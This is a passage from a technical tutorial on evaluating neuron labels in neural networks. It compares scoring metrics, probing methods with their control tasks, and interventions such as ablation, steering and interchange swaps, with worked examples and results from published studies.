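The scores also depended heavily on the list of candidate labels. With the 1,000 ordinary classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, positive predictive value scored 0.999, almost as high as correlation. When the researchers added 400 broader categories, each with an artificial output neuron, positive predictive value fell to 0.08, F1 to 0.88 and correlation to 0.94. A score that can't detect an overly broad label rarely causes trouble if no candidate contains another, but real lists of properties usually include nested ones,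 such as "dog" and "animal".

These results come mostly from output neurons, which are trained to match a label. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that hidden neurons may differ systematically from these. A hidden neuron may have no correct label, in which case the highest-scoring label is only the closest match among the candidates.

### What the passing scores can still miss

The researchers stress that passing the two tests is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes both, but adding the same constant to all of a neuron's activations can make it favour the wrong label. Suppose we count the French neuron as 2 when it is active and 1 otherwise, instead of 1 and 0. Its cosine similarity with "French" falls from 0.57 to 0.17, while its similarity with "any text at all" rises from 0.14 to 0.99. The next layer could cancel the added constant by adjusting its own constant, so the change makes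 no difference to the model. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to the activations of neurons trained to recognise features of birds, cosine similarity's score on the known-labels test fell from 0.90 to 0.04. Correlation was unaffected because it subtracts the average.

Correlation gives most weight to the largest activations. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on the only 20 recipes in a dataset of 10,000 inputs, 1 on 180 inputs that have nothing in common, and 0 on the rest. Its correlation with "recipe" is 0.96, but only a tenth of the active inputs are recipes, and F1 with a threshold of zero is 0.18. Correlation is the better summary if the weak activations are noise, while F1 is better if the model uses them. Reporting both scores at least shows that they disagree.

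A label can also score high without being specific to one neuron. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features that people had labelled in two language models. About 82% shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". That label might be correct for each feature, but it doesn't explain how the 101 differ. Scores that compare one feature with one label can't reveal this problem. The paper suggests also testing whether a label distinguishes a feature from its neighbours.

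All six scores compare a neuron's activations with properties of the input. A neuron that was active on every French input and on nothing else would get a perfect 1 on each, even if every weight from it to the next layer were zero.

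## What does probing accuracy say about a single neuron?

A probe is a classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. The scores discussed so far compare the two directly. A probe learns the connection from labelled examples, and its success on new examples shows how well someone could read the property off the activations. To build one, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Run the probing dataset through the network and record the activations, leaving the network itself unchanged.
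2. Set aside part of the dataset, often 15% to 25%, as a test set.
3. Adjust the probe's weights until its predictions fit the property marks on the rest.
4. Count how often the probe is right on the test set.

The usual choice is logistic regression, which gives each of the $d$ neurons in a layer a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{property} \mid a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 a_1 + \dots + w_d a_d + b)}}$$

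A layer can have thousands of neurons, so high probing accuracy for the whole layer is weak evidence about any one of them. To study single neurons, researchers train the probe on one neuron, limit it to a few, or examine the weights of a probe trained on the whole layer.

### A threshold on one neuron

Logistic regression on one neuron amounts to a threshold on its activation. The probe predicts "yes" when $wa + b$ is positive, which happens above a certain activation if $w$ is positive and below it if $w$ is negative. The two-by-two table for the French neuron therefore also shows the results of a one-neuron probe. The probe's accuracy is 98.6%, which is lower than the 99% achieved by always predicting "no".

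A probe trained to maximise accuracy would learn to always answer "no", because only 40% of the inputs that activate the neuron are French. Yet knowing whether the neuron is active removes half of the uncertainty about whether the text is French. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the success rates on French and non-French inputs. For this neuron it is 0.89, the same average that gave its AUROC in the two-by-two table, while always answering "no" scores 0.5. To train a probe for balanced accuracy, a researcher weights each French input 99 times as heavily as each non-French input.

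*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) balanced the two groups in this way during training but reported F1 on the test set. F1 depends on the base rate, and the property is usually far more common in probing datasets than in ordinary text. In the paper's dataset of nine languages, each language made up about 11% of the examples. At that base rate, our French neuron would have an F1 of 0.84 instead of 0.53.

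One of their neurons had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but fewer than half of its activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which are so rare among randomly chosen tokens that they barely affected the score.

### Probes with a few neurons

A $k$-sparse probe is a linear classifier that gives a nonzero weight to at most $k$ neurons. Trying every combination of neurons is infeasible because a layer of 2,048 neurons contains more than $10^{21}$ sets of eight. Gurnee and colleagues compared several faster ways to choose the neurons, using over 100 properties and seven language models of the Pythia family. The table gives the average F1 on test data, using the best layer for each model and property.

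| How the neurons were chosen | 1 neuron | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Largest difference in average activation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Highest mutual information | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Largest weights in a full probe | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Search for the best set, with a time limit | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The difference in averages took 0.3 seconds and the search took 53 seconds, so the difference in averages is a good choice for a first pass. Researchers haven't settled which method is best for small sets of neurons. Here the difference in averages did better than probe weights for one or two neurons and worse for larger sets. *From Isolation to Entanglement* repeated the comparison with correlated properties and found roughly the reverse, with the difference in averages starting to do better than probe weights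 somewhere between five and ten neurons.

In the first row, a random neuron has an F1 of 0.57, whereas always answering "yes" would score 0.33 on a dataset where a fifth of the examples have the property. Part of the reason may be that the researchers first narrowed each layer down to the 1,024 neurons whose averages differed most, and then reported the best layer. Still, an F1 of 0.83 should be judged against the random neuron's 0.57.

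One can also test a single unit without a classifier. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) rescales each unit by its typical strength, then uses training data to pick the unit whose average activation differs most between inputs with and without the property. That unit's absolute activation on new inputs is the prediction score. This tests the unit itself, because there are no trained weights that could improve the result.

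### Ranking neurons by the weights of a full probe

The other approach starts with every neuron. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained a linear probe and ranked the neurons by the absolute size of their weights. They added two penalties to the usual training loss, a combination known as the elastic net:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_i \log P(\text{correct label}_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_j |w_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j w_j^2$$

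The first penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, and the second spreads weight over neurons that behave alike. Using only the first is called lasso, and using only the second is called ridge.

To check the ranking, they kept only the top or bottom 10% of neurons and measured accuracy again, both with the probe as first trained and with a probe retrained on the neurons that were left. These are the results for English parts of speech in a translation model with 2,000 neurons:

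| Neurons kept | Original probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

The top neurons clearly do better, so the ranking is informative. But the bottom 200 neurons still reach 80.6% after retraining, which means that information about grammar is nearly everywhere in this model. A baseline that gives each word its most common part of speech, without using any activations, is right 91.6% of the time. The full probe beats this baseline by only two points, and the top 200 neurons fall short of it.

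Dalvi and colleagues also counted how many neurons held a quarter of the total weight for each property. A couple of neurons were enough for names of months, while nouns and verbs took several dozen. These counts depend on the assumption that a large weight marks an informative neuron.

### Why weights can mislead

That assumption fails when neurons are correlated. Suppose neuron B's activation is 4 on long texts and 0 on short ones. Neuron A's activation is the same, plus 1 if the text is French. French texts are as likely to be long as any others.

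| Text | Neuron A | Neuron B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, short | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| French, long | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Not French, short | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not French, long | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A probe can identify French perfectly by subtracting neuron B's activation from neuron A's, so it gives the two neurons weights of equal size and opposite sign. Neuron B ties for first place in the ranking because the probe uses it to cancel the effect of length, although B's activation contains no information about French. With a single threshold, neuron A alone reaches a balanced accuracy of only 0.75.

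Informative neurons can also get small weights. If two neurons are exact copies, any split of the weight between them gives the same predictions. Lasso's penalty is the same for every split in which both weights have the same sign, so it may give one copy a weight of zero. Ridge divides the weight equally, so ten copies of an excellent French detector would each get a tenth of it and could rank below a mediocre neuron that has no copies. Neurons with larger activations also need smaller weights to have the same effect on the prediction.

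A weight measures how much one probe relies on a neuron given all the other neurons. To find out how well the neuron predicts the property on its own, a researcher has to test it without the others.

### Memorisation and control tasks

A probe may also succeed by learning the task on its own. If it can identify words from the activations, for example, it could simply memorise a part-of-speech tag for each one. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. The network can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. Probe selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. (It has nothing to do with the class selectivity index.) They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model:

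| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have similar accuracy on the real tags, but the larger network could have got most of its score by memorising. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer.

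Memorisation is a smaller worry for single neurons, because a threshold has almost nothing to adjust and so can't memorise random tags for thousands of words. The greater danger is that a researcher picks the best of thousands of neurons, some of which will match a property by luck.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects to control tasks because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the ideal probe for the control task would simply memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random tags comes from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe reached 74% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

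A more serious limitation is that random labels don't control for confounding. If a neuron responds to accented letters, a probe for French trained on it will do well on real labels and badly on random ones. The probe will look selective even though the neuron responds to accents rather than to French. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they say high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

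A control can target a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run would succeed. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To control for this, the paper shuffled the labels only among states at the same position and subtracted the AUROC for the shuffled labels from the AUROC for the real ones. The difference was positive for all 50 main probes and averaged 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other. For French, one could shuffle the labels only among texts with the same number of accented letters.

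### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of how hard the property is to learn. Imagine sending the property marks to someone who already has the activations. Both sides train the same probe on the marks sent so far and use it to compress the next batch. The total number of bits is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{j > t_1} \log_2 p_j(c_j \mid a_j)$$

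Here $t_1$ is the size of the first batch, which both sides handle without a probe, $K$ is the number of possible labels, and $p_j$ is the probability that the latest probe gives to the correct label $c_j$. If the property follows a simple pattern in the activations, the probe learns it after a few examples and the remaining labels take few bits to encode, whereas a probe that has to memorise the labels keeps needing many bits for much longer.

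For the French neuron, sending 10,000 marks would take about 810 bits without the neuron and 400 with it, once the sender and receiver know the firing rates. The saving is the mutual information multiplied by the number of inputs. A probe on a whole layer has thousands of weights to learn and must save enough bits to make up for that.

On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). Its description length was shorter for the real tags (173,000 bits) than for the random ones (302,000 bits), as it should be. Of the ten probe designs Voita and Titov tried on that layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but none had a shorter description length for them. The method thus accounts for the size of the probe and the amount of training data, which Hewitt and Liang had to tune by hand. It doesn't help with confounding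 either, since a probe can easily learn from a confound such as accented letters.

### Good rankings and good classifiers

Researchers commonly test a ranking of neurons by training a probe on the top $k$. Antverg and Belinkov call this their first pitfall, because the resulting accuracy depends on the classifier as well as the ranking. They separated the two by crossing three rankings with two classifiers:

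- The linear ranking uses the weights of a linear probe.
- The Gaussian ranking adds one neuron at a time, choosing whichever most helps a classifier that assumes bell-shaped activations.
- The probeless ranking uses differences in average activation.

They gave each ranking, its reverse, and a random ranking to both the linear and the Gaussian classifier. They repeated this in 156 configurations, each a combination of a language, a grammatical attribute such as tense or gender, and a layer of multilingual BERT.

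The expected pattern, in which all three rankings beat the random order and the random order beats all the reversed ones, appeared in slightly less than half of the configurations. In some of the others, anyone comparing only accuracy would have concluded that the worst neurons were the best. In some configurations, the Gaussian classifier did better with random or even reversed neurons than the linear classifier did with its own top neurons, once the sets were large enough. In other configurations, the linear classifier with random or reversed neurons beat the Gaussian classifier with its best ones.

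The Gaussian classifier may have done well by memorising words. Its lower probe selectivity suggests this, and it did especially well on parts of speech, where memorising common words such as pronouns helps a lot. It failed where few neurons had bell-shaped activations, which may be why it sometimes did worse than always guessing the most common label.

The rankings themselves had some value. With the classifier held fixed, the top neurons usually beat random ones, which beat the bottom ones. With small sets of neurons, the linear classifier even did better using the Gaussian ranking than its own. A fair comparison therefore tests every ranking with the same classifier, and ideally repeats the test with others. This still doesn't show whether the model uses the chosen neurons, which is Antverg and Belinkov's second pitfall.

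*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) shows that accuracy can reveal little about a ranking of neurons. Linear classifiers trained on balanced part-of-speech datasets reached an accuracy of 0.81 with 30 random neurons from BERT, which has 768 neurons per layer, and 0.92 with 100. Since nobody knows which neurons are correct, the paper instead measures how much each method's top neurons overlap with a combined ranking from the other methods.

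| Method | Accuracy with 30 neurons | Agreement with other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Elastic-net weights | not reported | 0.51 |
| Lasso weights | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Intersection over union | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| Ridge weights | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Gaussian | not reported | 0.17 |
| Random | 0.81 | 0.02 |

Ridge had the highest accuracy but nearly the lowest agreement. The accuracy test may favour it, because the test is itself a linear classifier. Agreement is also biased, because three of the six methods are linear probes that differ only in their penalties, and this similarity raises their agreement scores. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could form a "lobby" and that a method that finds different but equally good neurons would score badly. All six methods also use the same data, so confounding could bias them all in the same way.

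The most convincing part of the result is how well the difference in averages, which involves no probe, agrees with the probe-based methods. Its agreement also fell less between the middle of BERT and the last layer, from 0.55 to 0.52, while the elastic net's fell from 0.54 to 0.39. Fan and colleagues attribute such drops to highly correlated neurons in the last layer, where one would expect weights to be least reliable.

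### One neuron, fifty neurons or a whole layer

Suppose the best single neuron predicts a property with a balanced accuracy of 0.75 and the best fifty together reach 0.95. This gain alone doesn't show that the network spreads the property over fifty neurons, because almost any probe improves with more neurons. In the comparison by Gurnee and colleagues, going from one neuron to eight raised F1 by 0.06 to 0.09 for chosen neurons and by 0.18 for random ones. Interpreting the gain requires comparing it with the gain for random sets of the same size, measured from a similar starting accuracy.

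Even a real gain has several possible causes, one of which is superposition. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to "social security" but not to other phrases containing only one of the two words. Several neurons separated these phrases almost perfectly, so a one-neuron probe would have seemed successful. But on ordinary text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. The sum of three of these neurons' activations separated "social security" from nearly everything else, because few other phrases activated all three.

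The property may also be a collection of narrower ones. The researchers found separate neurons for athletes in different sports, and a probe for "athlete" would need all of them. Each athlete activates only one of these neurons, so checking which neurons are active together can identify this case. A property such as "living female soccer player" could instead combine neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer. Those neurons would be active together, as in superposition, so the same check wouldn't distinguish the two. Extra neurons can also improve a probe's accuracy just by averaging out noise, or by cancelling an irrelevant influence as neuron B does.

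If a whole layer predicts a property but no small set of neurons does, there is no basis for saying that any one neuron encodes it. Gurnee and colleagues hoped to find a neuron for false statements. Sparse probes did poorly, and accuracy kept rising until it reached 90% with about 1,024 neurons. They suspect that the probe detected something like surprise at an unexpected ending rather than falsehood. The network might still represent the property as a direction, just as the sum of two mixed neurons can represent French. Or the probe might be combining features that the network represents separately. If a layer has one direction for "red" and another for "triangle", a linear probe can add them and make it look as if the layer has a feature for "red triangle".

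Recent studies measure how models organise information by the number of neurons a probe needs. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) applies sparse probes for 58 properties to 12 language models, to compare ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many smaller subnetworks. For the mixture-of-experts models, it reports the best layer based on the best expert. This selects from more candidates, which could raise those models' scores even if their neurons were no more specialised. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares neurons with the features of transcoders, networks trained to imitate a layer using only a few active features at a time. It warns that sparse probing can give high accuracy even when a feature doesn't represent the property, so it doesn't use these scores to conclude whether neurons or transcoder features represent properties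 better.

A neuron that predicts a property well may not be the only one that does. A sparse probe can omit a second neuron that carries the same information as the first, because including it would add little to the prediction. Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the neurons already found and running the probe again. If the score barely falls, the first neuron was one of several that predict the property, so it is, for example, "a French neuron" rather than "the French neuron".

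## What does changing a neuron's activation establish?

A neuron's activation could perfectly predict whether text is in French and still have no effect on what the model writes. To find out whether the model uses an activation, a researcher has to change it while the model runs and see whether the output changes. There are five common ways to do this.

| Intervention | New activation | Claim it tests |
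|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The output depends on the neuron |
| Mean ablation | The neuron's average over a dataset | The output depends on how the neuron varies between inputs |
| Resampling ablation | Its activation on a random other input | The same, using only values that really occur |
| Steering | The original plus a chosen amount, or a chosen high or low value | Pushing the neuron moves the output towards the property |
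| Interchange intervention | Its activation on a chosen second input | The neuron carries the information in which the two inputs differ |

Zero and mean ablation can disagree. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on every input. It carries no information, but the next layer may depend on receiving that 5, so setting the output to zero can do a lot of damage, while setting it to its mean, which is also 5, changes nothing. A neuron that is usually inactive normally outputs zero, so mean ablation gives the next layer an unusual value. That may be why Morcos and colleagues found mean ablation more damaging than zero ablation in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found the reverse in a few of their networks.

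Resampling ablation and interchange interventions both replace a neuron's activation with its activation on another input. In an interchange intervention, the researcher chooses that input so that the label predicts a particular new output.

### "The year after 2023 is"

Take the earlier example of a neuron labelled "years" and the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which the model continues with 2024. Suppose the neuron's activation is 3.1 on "2023" and 1.2 on "2000". Huang and colleagues would test it like this:

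1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the activation, 1.2.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but set this one neuron to 1.2 when the model reads the year. Leave everything before and beside it alone, and let the later layers respond.
3. Read the next word.

If the word is 2001, the model got the year from this neuron. If it is still 2024, the model got the year from somewhere else. If it is "the" or 1987, the swap disturbed the model, but not in the way the label predicts. The share of input pairs that give the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy:

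$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{pairs where the swap gives the predicted output}}{\text{all pairs tested}}$$

There are usually too many pairs to test all of them, so researchers sample them at random, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains. The model also has to solve the task without any intervention, or a wrong answer could reflect its inability to do the task.

Zero ablation is a much less specific test. If the model stops answering 2024 when the neuron's activation is set to zero, the neuron might carry the year, the instruction to add one, or something the model needs for any sentence.

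An interchange intervention tests only the difference between its two prompts. A neuron could respond equally to every year and help the model recognise that the prompt contains one. Swapping its activations between "2000" and "2023" would then change nothing, because they are the same. To test whether the neuron encodes that a year is present, the second prompt must not name one, as in "The year after college is". Huang and colleagues allowed for words such as "college" in their inputs. A failed swap between two years refutes only the claim that the neuron encodes which year the prompt names.

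### Matched controls

A drop in overall performance doesn't support any specific label, because removing almost any useful component makes a model worse. Suppose that ablating the French neuron raises the model's average prediction error on French text by 0.30. If the error on Spanish text rises by 0.02, most of the damage is specific to French. If it rises by 0.29, the neuron does something the model needs for both languages, and "French" is the wrong label for its role. The control texts should resemble the French texts in topic, length and difficulty. The researcher should also ablate other neurons with similar activations, to check that this doesn't raise the error on French text just as much.

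Lo and colleagues fine-tuned small language models to pick out names in text, then removed the half of the neurons most associated with locations. In one of the models, DistilBERT, the F1 score over all kinds of names fell 96%, from 0.937 to 0.034, and the score on location names fell 95%. Performance on other names suffered just as badly, so the result gives no reason to call the removed neurons location neurons, although Lo and colleagues take it as confirmation that they had removed the most important ones. In a second model, DistilGPT2, removing a random half of the neurons did more damage than removing the location half.

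### Do selective units matter more?

If a network relies on its selective units, removing one should hurt performance more than removing an unselective unit. Morcos and colleagues tested this by ablating units one at a time in three image classifiers. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the damage to performance from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective units mattered no more than others. The researchers suggested that studying highly selective units might mislead people about how networks work.

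Earlier work had measured the damage from removing units over all classes together. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured it for each class separately. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit cut accuracy on waterfalls by 50%. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit cut accuracy by over 10% on at least one class.

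The largest of 365 drops will look big partly by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also ablated random directions (random mixtures of units). This did less damage to the worst-hit class than ablating single units did, which is good evidence that the network relies on some individual units for particular classes. It is weaker evidence that selectivity identifies the right class. When they used selectivity scores to predict which class removing a unit would hurt most, they were right for 38% of units in networks they hadn't used to train the predictor. That is impressive with 365 classes to choose from, but a label based on the same scores would be wrong for most units.

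An average can also hide improvements. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that removing 10% or 25% of the units in single layers of VGG-19, another image classifier, raised accuracy on some classes.

Amjad and colleagues replied differently, by ranking neurons and removing them cumulatively so that a backup neuron couldn't compensate for the loss of a single one. Across a whole network, they confirmed that neurons with high selectivity or mutual information mattered no more than others. Within a single layer, however, removing the high-ranked neurons usually reduced performance more than removing random ones. The two results are compatible because neurons in later layers are more informative but also more redundant, so they appear to matter less than early neurons despite carrying more information. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship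 within groups reverses when the groups are pooled.

This explains only part of the disagreement. Morcos and colleagues also analysed each layer of their CIFAR-10 network separately and still found a negative relationship in the early layers. Their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks trained with it. How well selectivity predicts damage therefore seems to depend on the training method.

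### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it. It can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, controlled selectivity during training by adding the average class selectivity index, $\overline{SI}$, to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \, \overline{SI}$$

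A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. In ResNet18 trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, a penalty that lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Even at a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was no worse than in the ordinary network. A smaller network lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 when its selectivity fell 20-fold. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network.

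The selectivity might have shifted from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity, and found that this maximum fell too. Their result is strong evidence that image classifiers can do without much class selectivity. It doesn't show that an ordinary network doesn't rely on its selective units, because a network trained with a penalty on selectivity may solve the task differently. It also doesn't cover properties other than classes, such as fur or wheels.

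Selective units may matter mainly while a network is learning. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked a larger network, ResNet-50, as it trained on the full ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training data, then fell back within a few more passes in all but the last group of layers. Penalising selectivity from the start impaired learning, but penalising it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. Some selective units in trained networks may therefore be left over from early training and no longer needed.

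Their ablations fit this account only loosely. In the early and middle layers, removing selective units did more damage early in training than later, but removing random units did even more damage at every stage. In the last group of layers, selective units mattered throughout training. It is also unclear how general the early need for selectivity is, since ResNet18 did well even when selectivity was penalized from the beginning.

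### The best neurons for probing and the best for steering

The second pitfall Antverg and Belinkov describe is assuming that the neurons that best predict a property are the ones the model uses. To test this, they changed the top neurons in multilingual BERT according to the linear, Gaussian and probeless rankings from their probing experiments, then checked which word the model predicted. A change counted as a success only if the new word had the same dictionary form as the original but a different value of the property. For tense, "makes" should become "made", while "make" and "prepared" count as failures.

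They moved each chosen neuron towards the average for the new label:

$$a_k \leftarrow a_k + \alpha_k \left( q_k(z') - q_k(z) \right)$$

Here $q_k(z)$ is neuron $k$'s average activation on words with the old label and $q_k(z')$ its average on words with the new one. The multiplier $\alpha_k$ ran from 8 for the top-ranked neuron down to 0 for the lowest. These are the results for the second layer, at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping:

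| Property | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39% (60 neurons) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |

The Gaussian ranking was the best for probing with small sets of neurons, but here it comes last in every row. The probeless ranking, which usually trailed the other two in probing, comes first or nearly first while changing no more neurons than either of them. The information that neurons encode overlaps with the information the model uses, since changing the top neurons in every ranking worked better than changing random ones, but a researcher can't use a probe to determine which neurons to change.

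The comparison somewhat favours the probeless ranking. That ranking picks the neurons whose average activations differ most between labels, and the intervention changes each neuron in proportion to the same difference, so it changes the probeless neurons most. Changing them also caused more errors of the wrong kind, as one would expect from larger changes.

The choice of intervention mattered even more than the ranking. Steering 50 neurons from the probeless ranking for Spanish gender changed 49% of the predicted words, and 37% of all predictions changed in the intended way. Setting the same neurons to zero produced errors on 1% of words, none of the intended kind. A researcher who tried only zero ablation would have concluded that the model doesn't use these neurons for gender.

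### GPT-4's labels under intervention

The audit of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL also included interchange interventions. Huang and colleagues grouped neurons with similar labels, such as numbers, verbs and locations. They swapped activations while the model did tasks that depend on the labelled property, including converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital. For each task they chose neurons by GPT-4's labels and scores, at random, or by how strongly their activations correlated with the relevant words. They compared the interchange accuracy of the three methods, using the same number of neurons for each.

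Swapping neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels worked about as well as swapping random ones, except for numbers, where it worked better. Swapping neurons chosen by correlation worked far better than either. In the first layer, swapping the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations had about 80% of the effect of swapping the entire layer. Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer as predicted.

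This result counts strongly against using GPT-4's labels to edit a model, because they were barely more useful than picking neurons at random. It is weaker evidence against the labels as descriptions, because the correlation method used the test inputs themselves, while GPT-4 had seen only excerpts of ordinary text. Neurons with the same label can also have different roles. Huang and colleagues suggest that a first-layer neuron labelled "numerical values" may detect a number, while one in a middle layer may help compare two numbers. Swapping their activations together tests the whole group's role in one task.

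### When the model uses a neuron but removing it changes nothing

If two neurons always have the same activation and the later layers can rely on either, removing one may do no harm. Many neurons can be redundant in this way. In one layer of a network that Amjad and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, 100 of the 500 neurons were enough for full accuracy, and the network lost its ability to classify images only after they had removed about 250. Ablating those neurons one at a time would probably have made most of them look useless.

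They also describe the opposite case. Suppose two neurons are each active half the time, and the answer is "yes" exactly when one is active and the other isn't. Neither neuron alone has any mutual information with the answer, but together they determine it, so removing either ruins the prediction. A search based on single-neuron statistics would miss both. Ablating neurons in pairs or groups helps with redundancy, though damage from removing a group doesn't show what any one member does.

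Later layers can also compensate for an ablated neuron. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite evidence from language models that some components stay inactive until an earlier component fails, then perform its function. An ablation then measures only the damage that remains after this compensation. To estimate the neuron's own contribution, a researcher can hold the later components at their pre-ablation activations so that they can't respond to the change.

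Retraining can hide a neuron's importance more completely. After Lo and colleagues reduced DistilBERT's F1 to 0.034, two more passes through the training data brought it back to 0.915. Other neurons, many in earlier layers, took on the location property, and these tended to have responded to something similar already. Anyone who measured the model only after retraining would conclude that the removed neurons hardly mattered. But the retraining data taught the model to recognise names again, so the recovery doesn't mean that the property had survived elsewhere in usable form. The damage before retraining is therefore the relevant measure for labelling a neuron.

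### When changing a neuron works but the model doesn't normally use it that way

An intervention can also produce the predicted output even if the model doesn't normally use the neuron that way. The simplest case is when the intervention pushes the activation far outside its normal range. Suppose the top-ranked neuron for tense averages 1 on present-tense verbs and 2 on past-tense ones. With a multiplier of 8, Antverg and Belinkov's method would raise a typical present-tense activation from 1 to 9. If "makes" then becomes "made", the neuron can change the tense at 9, but the model may not use the difference between 1 and 2. Replacing an activation with its mean can also create an unnatural value, because a neuron that is always either 0 or 10 never outputs 5. Copying activations from real inputs avoids impossible values for a single neuron, but its value may still never occur together with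 those of the other neurons.

Makelov and colleagues found a less obvious version when researchers change a direction, a weighted combination of neurons. Their example is a network with three hidden neurons. For an input $x$, the activations are $x$, 0 and $x$, and the output is

$$y = 0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3 = x$$

The first neuron has no effect on the output, the second never varies, and only the third passes on the input. If we run the network on 1 and copy in the direction "$h_1 + h_2$" from a run on 5, we give the average of $h_1$ and $h_2$ its value from that run and leave their difference unchanged.

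| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1 with the direction from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The swap uses variation in a neuron that affects nothing to switch on a neuron that is otherwise always off. The output is therefore 5, the same as if the direction carried the input. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

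They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John hands over a bottle of milk. The sentence stops just before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". They used optimisation to find a direction among the neurons of one layer that seemed to carry the order of the names. Swapping that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%, but swapping all the layer's activations at once increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no path to the output, the effect fell from 47% to 13.5%. A direction they found in the running total to which every layer adds its output kept most of its effect under the same check, falling only from 141% to 128%.

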